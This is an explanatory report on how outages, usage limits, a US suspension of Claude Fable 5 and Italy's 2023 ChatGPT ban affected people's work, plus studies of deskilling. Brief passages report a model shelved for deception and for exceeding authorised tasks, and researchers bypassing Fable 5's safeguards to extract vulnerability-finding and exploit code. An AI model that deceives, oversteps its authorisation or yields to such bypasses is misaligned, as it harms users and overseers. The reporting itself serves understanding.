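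Customers rarely know what the share is, because suppliers don't publish a full list of what they depend on. The availability figures allow a rough check. If ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%, independent failures would overlap for about three minutes in 90 days, far less than the overlap on 3 September. That is some evidence against independence, but one day isn't enough to be sure. The published percentages also probably give partial failures little weight, so independent incidents would overlap more often than the calculation implies.

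Suppliers can also fail together without sharing any equipment. If they all get their heaviest use during American working hours, they are all most likely to run short of capacity then. Customers who leave a failed service may overload the one they move to, though none of the suppliers reported this on 3 September.

### Limits, prices and models that never arrive

A supplier that is short of computing capacity has to decide whose use to limit. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic had struggled to meet developers' needs and had responded with strict usage caps and a move towards charging by use. Subscribers on two of its plans had lower limits for Claude Code at peak hours. A developer who reached the limit lost access to the agent, as in an outage, but the status page would have shown no problem.

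On 6 May 2026, Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction in usage limits and doubled the amount of Claude Code that paying subscribers could use in any five hours. New capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre helped make this possible. The deal for that capacity made subscribers less likely to lose access by reaching a limit, but it may have made Claude and Grok more likely to go down at the same time, because both use that data centre.

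Suppliers can also raise prices, choose their customers or retire a model. When a supplier retires a model, teams that wrote their instructions and tests around it have to redo some of that work for the next one.

A supplier may also decide not to release a model at all. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks people had authorised.

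No customer lost a tool they were using, so the only harm to them was to plans they had made around the release. Going without the agent might also have saved them some trouble, because an agent that exceeds its instructions needs more checking, and a shop that had given it access to the payment system could have lost more than it gained. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

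Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept those abilities from the public.

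On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models, inside or outside the United States. The US had applied export controls to the chips and tools behind AI for years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first such control on specific AI models.

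A directive about foreigners led Anthropic to disable both models for all customers, because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Estimating users' locations from their internet addresses wouldn't have helped, since the directive covered a French engineer working in California but not an American working in Paris. Anthropic also asked AWS, which offered the models too, to disable them in every region.

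The government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access only for foreign nationals. Americans also lost the models because of how Anthropic complied, although it's hard to see what else the company could have done that evening. A supplier that already had proof of its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that users would have to provide such proof in future.

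The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail, so most of the public information about it comes from Anthropic. By the company's account, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Stanciuc mentions another bypass, which a well-known figure claimed on X two days before the order.

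There is a reasonable case for acting on a report like that. If one way past the safeguards worked, officials couldn't rule out that others would unlock the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners. The model was available to hundreds of millions of people, and experts had warned that models of this class could greatly speed up attacks on banks, which often run on old and interconnected systems. Waiting for a full investigation would have left the model open. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly defended putting national security ahead of the company's revenue.

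Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the reported bypass was narrow, and that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration. It argued that no company can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, and had called for one that same week, but it wants a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

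The comparison with other models is good evidence that this particular report revealed little that attackers couldn't already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The comparison is weaker evidence about what a different bypass might have unlocked, which was presumably the larger worry. The company's complaint about procedure seems stronger, because a supplier can't easily fix or dispute a problem that the order doesn't describe. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was easing by June, and none of these accounts shows that it influenced the order, but published reasons would have made it easier to rule out that influence.

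The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, starting with its own products.

The terms of use had also changed. On most subscriptions, customers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A team that got its model back on 1 July might have found it more expensive and slightly less useful than before.

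The published availability figures do not show the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic's figure for the Claude website and app was 99.4% for the 90 days to 4 September, a period that includes the whole suspension, because its other models kept working. A team that had built its work around Fable 5 on the day of its release would have had it for at most 78% of the time up to 4 September. That team would have lost about 35 times as many hours to the suspension as to all the outages counted in the 99.4% figure.

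The failure on 3 September also called for a different backup from the June order. In June, customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. In September, Opus 4.8 failed along with Fable and Mythos, so only another supplier's model or one running on the team's own computers would have helped.

### When only some requests get through

Since Fable 5's return, any request its classifiers block goes to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user gets a notice. The team can still use a model for that request, though a weaker one.

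Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers block requests to find security vulnerabilities, because a defender and an attacker might ask for the same thing. If the online shop's developer asks the agent whether customers could tamper with the discount codes stored in their browsers, the question might well go to Opus 4.8 instead. The deferral rules in an earlier section passed a case to whoever was more likely to get it right, but this rule is meant to prevent misuse, so it can pass a case to a model that is more likely to get it wrong.

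A low rate of blocking can still affect most long tasks. Suppose classifiers block 2% of a team's requests at random and an agent makes 50 requests to complete a task. The chance that at least one of them goes to the weaker model is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

Blocked requests probably cluster in security work, so some teams would hardly notice them and others would run into them constantly. The notice is useful to a reviewer, who can spend more time checking the weaker model's work. It's less useful if an agent receives it overnight and carries on.

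### What governments can do, and what they want to be able to do

A government can cut people off from every online model at once by shutting down the internet. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) records prolonged government-directed shutdowns in Uganda and Iran in the first quarter of 2026. A second online supplier would not have given a team access during those shutdowns.

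In the US, the June directive showed that the Commerce Department can use export controls to remove a model already on sale, with no notice. Ten days earlier, the president had issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they can test both before release. The commitment is voluntary, but it could allow officials to raise some objections before any customer depends on the model.

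The European Union has a more formal power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). An EU restriction would probably be easier to apply selectively than the American order, because a supplier can estimate a customer's location much more accurately than their citizenship. A European team could then lose a model that its competitors elsewhere kept.

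Members of the US Congress want to give the government legal power to block dangerous advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would grant this power, create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

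Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

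For a team that uses these models, the timing of a decision matters as much as who makes it. If a regulator refuses to approve a model before release, the team does without a new model, as OpenAI's customers did in September, but if the regulator blocks it afterwards, the team loses one it already had, as Fable 5's users did in June. Requiring approval before release would make such losses rarer but couldn't prevent them. The US government and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release, and the order still came three days after it.

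## What happened to work when access was lost

The order on Claude Fable 5 took away the best model its users had but left them the next best. A ban or an outage can take away a whole tool. People can also lose promised help partway through a task, which may leave them worse off than if nobody had promised it. These losses differ greatly in how much harm they do, and nearly all the evidence is about short losses.

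### Losing the best model but keeping the next best

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the 19-day suspension to measure how much Fable 5 had been helping programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can credit the model in the code it helps write, so public pull requests on GitHub sometimes show which model a developer used. Hua's main measure was the merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days.

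Comparing the merge rates of two models across all their users can mislead. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, the stronger model. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Much of the original gap came from differences in who used each model and on what projects.

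The suspension allowed a fairer test because the same people lost the model and got it back for a reason unrelated to their work. Something else could still have changed that June, such as the start of the holidays. Hua accounted for this using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose developers who lose a model go from merging 94% of their pull requests to 91%, while developers who never used it go from 93% to 92%. The method attributes two points of the first group's three-point drop to losing the model. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

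The group of interest was 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 in their pull requests and never Fable 5. Hua divided the period into four phases, leaving out the days right after each change:

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Share of the 297 developers' Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 |
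|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet available |
| Available | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspended | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% |
| Restored | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of these pull requests named Opus 4.8. That model had solved 69.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, while Fable 5 had solved 80.0%.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the difference could easily be chance. Because developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything, the estimated gain for each pull request that did use it is larger, at 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

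Hua also compared the two phases in which nobody had Fable 5, where the method should show a difference of about zero. The merge rate was 2.6 points lower in the phase before the release (−6.2 to +1.1). This difference could also be due to chance, but it is larger than the main estimate, which suggests that a small benefit from Fable 5 would be hard to detect in this study.

To get more precise results, Hua looked at five occasions in 2026 when developers moved from one Claude model to a newer one. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the work of 1,208 developers in the week before each release with their work in the week after. These developers chose to switch, so this part of the study isn't a natural experiment.

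| Outcome | Effect of access to Fable 5 | Change after moving to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Closed without merging | −0.5 points (−3.0 to +2.1) | +0.5 points (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| Pull requests merged per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |
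| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

### What an unchanged merge rate can tell us

Hua suggests that the better models made so little difference because developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. This is plausible, because either model could probably have repaired the online shop's discount codes, and doing better on hard problems would not have helped there. Hua also found no sign that developers gave the newer models harder work, judging by the length of their descriptions and the share of new features, though these are rough measures.

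But the merge rate had little room to rise, because the Fable 5 users merged about 92% of all their pull requests within seven days even during the suspension. The study can't rule out a gain of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, which would mean that Fable 5 saved about half of the pull requests that would otherwise have failed.

A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer thought the work was good enough. If the weaker model had needed an extra hour of correction before the developer opened the pull request, the merge rate would have looked the same.

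Some of that lost time should show up as fewer pull requests. The Fable 5 users opened an average of 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. This is fairly good evidence that their work didn't stall, although Hua had no reliable comparison group. The comparison developers' activity fell throughout the period because of how Hua had selected them.

Another weakness is that only about 7% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests during the suspension carried a Claude label. For the rest, nobody can tell whether an agent wrote the code, or which one. When Hua repeated the analysis on all their pull requests, the estimate was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Weighting every developer equally, instead of every pull request, raised it to +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). That was the only statistically significant result among the many versions of the suspension estimate, so it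 may be due to chance, but the typical developer may have benefited more than the most prolific ones.

The low use of Fable 5 after its return is also hard to interpret. Developers may have found that Opus 4.8 was good enough. But Anthropic had also limited how much of their allowance subscribers could spend on Fable 5, and it released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

These developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which is the study's most important limit for a team deciding how much to worry about a withdrawal. They had hardly had time to reorganise their work around it, and most went back to a model they had used the week before, with the same coding agent still available. The study is good evidence that such developers can lose the best model for a few weeks and keep merging code at about the usual rate, but it isn't evidence of what would happen to a team that had spent a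 year giving Fable 5 work no other model could do.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 is the closest thing to a national experiment in losing an AI tool. The country's data protection authority ordered the block on 31 March over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access on 28 April. ChatGPT was then four months old and far less capable than current models. Italian programmers could also still use the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot, so they had not lost all AI tools.

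*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days at the start of the ban and then recovered. The revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found no overall fall. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied all four weeks of the ban and found a modest fall. All three papers used difference-in-differences on GitHub activity.

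| | First version (2023) | Revised version (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period of the ban studied | First five working days | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Effect on output | Half as many developers publishing releases for two days | No significant overall change | Down 6.4% |

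The 50% figure is weak evidence. It covers only releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day, about 2.4% of these developers published a release. The Italian sample had fewer than a thousand of them, so the finding depends on roughly two dozen missing releases over two days. Broader measures of the same developers' activity showed no significant change.

In the revised version, the ban seemed to help less experienced developers. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers' output didn't change much, but they resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners answers they couldn't recognise as wrong. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions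 contained errors, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite: ChatGPT raised productivity most among the least experienced. They argue that four days is too short to see the effect, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That seems a reasonable explanation for the lack of an overall decline. A beginner might also get more done in the first few days by no longer chasing wrong answers, then get stuck on a problem that ChatGPT could have explained, but neither study tests this. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output.

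The longer study found effects beyond the amount of code developers wrote. During the ban, they took up new programming languages 8.4% less. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more. A team that measured only its code output during a loss of access could miss both effects.

The 6.4% fall is an average over all Italian developers on GitHub, many of whom presumably didn't use ChatGPT. If a third of them did, and the ban affected nobody else, the users would have lost about 19% of their output. But anything else that happened in Italy that month and not in France or Portugal could have contributed to the fall.

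Many Italians also got round the ban. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the week, use of Tor bridges rose by about 9%. These are hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are. Some companies forbid such tools on work devices, so people may have found the ban easier to avoid at home. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their own checks that these workarounds didn't materially affect their results. If they did, losing ChatGPT did more harm than the study estimates.

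A VPN can restore access only if the provider still serves users elsewhere. It worked in 2023, when OpenAI had blocked users in Italy, but would not have helped during the suspension of Fable 5, because Anthropic had turned the model off for everyone.

### What investors thought the ban would cost

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, examined share prices during the ban. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed similar European companies by about 8.7%. *A cautionary tale* (2023), published by WashU, where some of the researchers worked, presents the study as evidence that the ban hurt companies' productivity as well as influencing investors.

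The lost work can't explain a fall that large. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6%, while a fall of 8.7% equals nearly 16 months of profit. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or stricter rules on AI in general. The figure is better evidence of how much investors worried about a long loss of access than of what four weeks without ChatGPT cost.

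### What happens during an outage

Outages are useful to researchers because they are frequent and users rarely expect them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 suppliers of AI and related services, and examined how some of these incidents affected people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records when new programs are released and when existing ones trade, so Wu could study building software separately from running it.

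After an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs changed as follows:

| Day | Accounts releasing programs, compared with usual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

According to Wu, the second dip occurs because an outage delays programs that developers are still writing and would have released two days later, as well as those ready for final testing. Over the first three days, the shortfalls add up to 0.85 of a normal day's releases. The rebound on the fourth day makes up 0.23, leaving a net loss of about 0.6 of a day. Developers may have caught up further after the fourth day, when the estimates end. The rebound could also be chance, and under one of Wu's two methods of calculating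 the margin of error, the four-day total is consistent with no loss.

Programs already in use kept trading at 99% of their usual rate (96% to 102%). They follow rules that developers set in advance, so they don't need a language model once they are running. Similarly, a shop could keep using discount codes that an agent had already repaired, but if its customers talk to an AI system at the checkout, it would lose that service as soon as the supplier failed.

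The blockchain doesn't show who used which AI tool, so the link to coding assistants is indirect. But the same accounts kept creating other kinds of contract at nearly the usual rate, which makes a general problem with the internet or the blockchain a less likely explanation. The results were weaker on a second blockchain, Base. The number of developers releasing trading programs there fell by 12% two days after an outage, but the hourly rate of new programs didn't change during outages across all suppliers.

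The drop on Ethereum was larger than anything Hua found, even though these outages lasted only hours and other suppliers were usually still working. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they cover different people and use different measures. One possible reason for the difference is that Fable 5's users could choose another model in the same tool. A developer whose whole supplier fails has to set up another tool and explain the task again, and may prefer to wait if the outage will probably be over by evening.

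Private investors also traded shares less while ChatGPT was down. Xiaoxue He reports in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. This suggests that some of them use ChatGPT to decide what to buy and sell. We can't tell from these figures whether the outages left them worse off, because some of the trades they skipped may have been bad ones.

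NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the AI assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's call-centre study stopped working, customer-support agents who had been using it continued to outperform those who had never had it. They had apparently learned some of its answers. A tool can therefore leave people better at their jobs after they lose access to it, at least if it has been suggesting things for them to say rather than doing the whole task.

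### Four days without any language model

The closest evidence on losing access to every language model at once is a small study in South Korea. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked heavy users of language models to stop using them for four working days. Ten people, most of them students, completed the study. They wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

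Participants responded in several ways that might not show up in output figures. They postponed tasks until the study was over or gave them up. They accepted lower standards; one decided that emails to a professor didn't need perfect English. Some underestimated how long work would take, and one rearranged their schedule or worked overtime. Many were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they worried about being a burden, but two who did ask found people more helpful than the models. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

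The study had only ten participants, too few to show how common these effects are, and no comparison group. It also probably understates how much a real loss of access would disrupt work, because participants knew when it would end and could prepare for it, whereas a real outage can come the night before a deadline. One student said they wouldn't have taken part if they had had a coding assignment that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT.

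*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of an unplanned ChatGPT outage in December 2024. Users expressed frustration, anxiety and a good deal of humour, but their comments don't show how much work the outage stopped them from doing.

### When promised help fails

Losing access to AI can harm people's work more than having it would have helped, if they planned the work around using it. An experiment presented at the AMCIS conference on information systems in 2026 tested this with 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, to work with ChatGPT throughout, or to expect ChatGPT and then lose it through a staged technical fault. The students did timed verbal, quantitative and writing tasks based on an entrance exam for graduate school.

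Students who had ChatGPT throughout did better on the quantitative task, but verbal scores didn't differ between the groups. Students who lost access wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected help. Losing access therefore seems to have left them worse off than if they had expected to work unaided from the start.

The researchers then offered the students a chance to improve their answers with what they called an advanced AI model, which actually gave wrong answers. The students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the wrong ones. Losing access seems to have made them more willing to accept whatever AI offered next, rather than more suspicious of it.

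These results are preliminary, and the published abstract doesn't include effect sizes. With about 24 students in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was large, at around 0.8 standard deviations. When small experiments do find a difference, their estimates also tend to be too large. The students who lost ChatGPT had just done the tasks under worse conditions, so they may have had good reason to doubt their answers, and accepting the new model's help could have been sensible.

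The call-centre and student results can be consistent, though they seem to conflict. The support agents had used their assistant long enough to learn from it, and the study compared them with people who had never had one. The students had no time to learn anything from ChatGPT before it failed. If both findings are right, an outage most harms people who rely on a tool without having learned from it.

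The experiment also suggests that the usual estimate of the work lost in an outage is incomplete. Suppose the shop's developer finishes ten repairs a day with the agent and four by hand. By the usual estimate, a day's outage loses six repairs. If the developer spends part of the morning trying to reconnect and finishes only three, the loss is seven. If they then accept the agent's work too readily when access returns, some of the next day's repairs may also be faulty.

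### Why a long loss is different

Most of the work people can't do during a short loss of access still needs doing when access returns. To see how the length of the loss matters, suppose the same developer usually finishes ten repairs a day with the best model, but nine with the next best. Once the best model returns, they can work late and finish twelve a day, which reduces the backlog by two repairs a day. The suspension of Fable 5 covered 12 weekdays, so the table compares a loss of that length with a loss of one day.

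| What the developer loses | Backlog after 1 day | Days of working late to clear it | Backlog after 12 days | Days of working late to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best model only | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| All AI | 6 | 3 | 72 | 36 |
| All AI, with a disrupted first day | 7 | 3.5 | 73 | 36.5 |

Disruption on the first day adds about a sixth to the setback from losing access for one day, and almost nothing to the setback from a longer loss. Having another model to use makes a much bigger difference, especially when the loss lasts longer. The studies broadly fit this pattern. Fable 5's users carried on with Opus 4.8 and showed no measurable drop, while the trading developers fell behind for a few days and then seem to have partly caught up. A short loss of access therefore seems mostly to delay work, and the delay matters little unless something is due that day.

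Multiplying the harm from one day without access by the number of days would be a poor way to estimate the harm from a long loss. Some harms would grow faster than this calculation implies. People who work late for 36 days will make mistakes, and customers with broken discount codes won't wait seven weeks. Other harms would shrink as people found new tools, relearned how to do the work, or dropped the least important tasks. The Italian studies don't show which effect is stronger. The four-week estimate is worse than the four-day one, but they come from different researchers using different measures.

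No study has measured a long loss of a tool that people had organised their work around. The longest loss anyone has studied is the four weeks in Italy, and few companies could have come to depend on ChatGPT within four months of its release. A company where AI writes most of the code, like the one that told its engineers to double their output, may no longer have enough people to write it by hand again.

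A long loss would also be hard to measure if it affected everyone, because difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that keeps its access. A regional loss would be easier to study. If the European Commission restricted a widely used model for six months, researchers could compare European teams with similar teams elsewhere, though they would have to allow for Europeans who kept access through a VPN.

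## How people keep the ability to work without the machine

The developer in the last section could still finish four repairs a day without the coding agent. A developer who had spent two years approving an agent's changes might finish fewer, and one who had learned the job with an agent might finish none.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

By the early 1980s, many industrial plants and aircraft ran automatically most of the time, with a person on hand to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leaves the person with a harder job than before. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and occasionally has to take control of a process that has already gone wrong. Taking control then requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than operators used to get.

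An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years only watching may now perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The shop's developer would have similar trouble taking over code that the agent wrote last month.

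Bainbridge noticed that operators of the first automated plants had learned by running plants manually, an advantage later generations wouldn't have. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them simulators if that isn't practical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general ways of solving problems. Systems that rarely need a person to step in may therefore need the most spending on training.

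Some operators seem to have wanted practice at running the process by hand. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Losing an old skill

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. The best-known measurement for modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it for some patients.

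The centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021, and a trial then randomly assigned the days on which it was on or off. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done on days when the AI was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the result.

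The AI-on and AI-off days were random, but the comparison between the earlier and later months was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or their new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

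One of the study's results supports this objection. On days when doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before it arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but these tools usually raise detection, so a fall even with the tool's help suggests that something else changed. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if they had just had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

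Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors with a machine marking growths may have put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. This does no harm until the machine is missing or wrong, so van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to measure performance with and without it separately. In a reply printed alongside the letter, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

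A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
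|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of which of them did more of the examinations in the last phase. Neither group clearly got better or worse, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors averaged only about 134 examinations each with the AI, so the trial can't show what several years of use would do.

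Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, doctors may look less carefully when AI is usually available and recover once they know it is gone. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, and it would matter much less when AI is withdrawn for a long time than when it fails unexpectedly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

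### Failing to learn a new one

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics classes at a high school, with nearly a thousand students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some students practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that had safeguards for learning, and some without AI. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

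The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students did 48% better in practice with the ordinary chatbot and 127% better with the safeguarded one. When the researchers took access away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards largely prevented the drop in scores.

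The experiment is stronger evidence than the Polish study because it had a comparison group over the same period, but it covers only teenagers learning mathematics for a small part of a school year. Employees who are responsible for the work might ask for more explanations and fewer answers than the students did. However, *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites research in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term harm. It also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers used AI while learning a new software library. On average, they gained little speed and ended up worse at reading and debugging code without help.

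AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than those trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. Trainees using such a tool still have to look at the growth it points out and decide what it is, whereas a chatbot that solves an equation may leave the student nothing to do.

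An employer would need different remedies for skills that have faded and skills that were never learned. A developer who used to write code well may need a few weeks to recover the skill, whereas one who never learned needs the training they missed and somebody able to teach them.

### How much work has to pass through people

Singh and colleagues model the decision of a firm whose machine usually outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. The firm chooses h, the share of work that passes through people, who might review it closely or do it themselves. The machine fails with probability π, and people then have to manage alone. With φ for the speed of learning and d for the speed of decay, a worker's skill changes like this:

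skill next period = skill now + (1 − π) × [φπh − d(1 − h)] × (machine's level − skill now).

In the square brackets, φπh is what people learn from the failures they deal with, and d(1 − h) is what they forget by leaving the rest to the machine. Skill stays constant when the two are equal, which happens when

h = d / (φπ + d).

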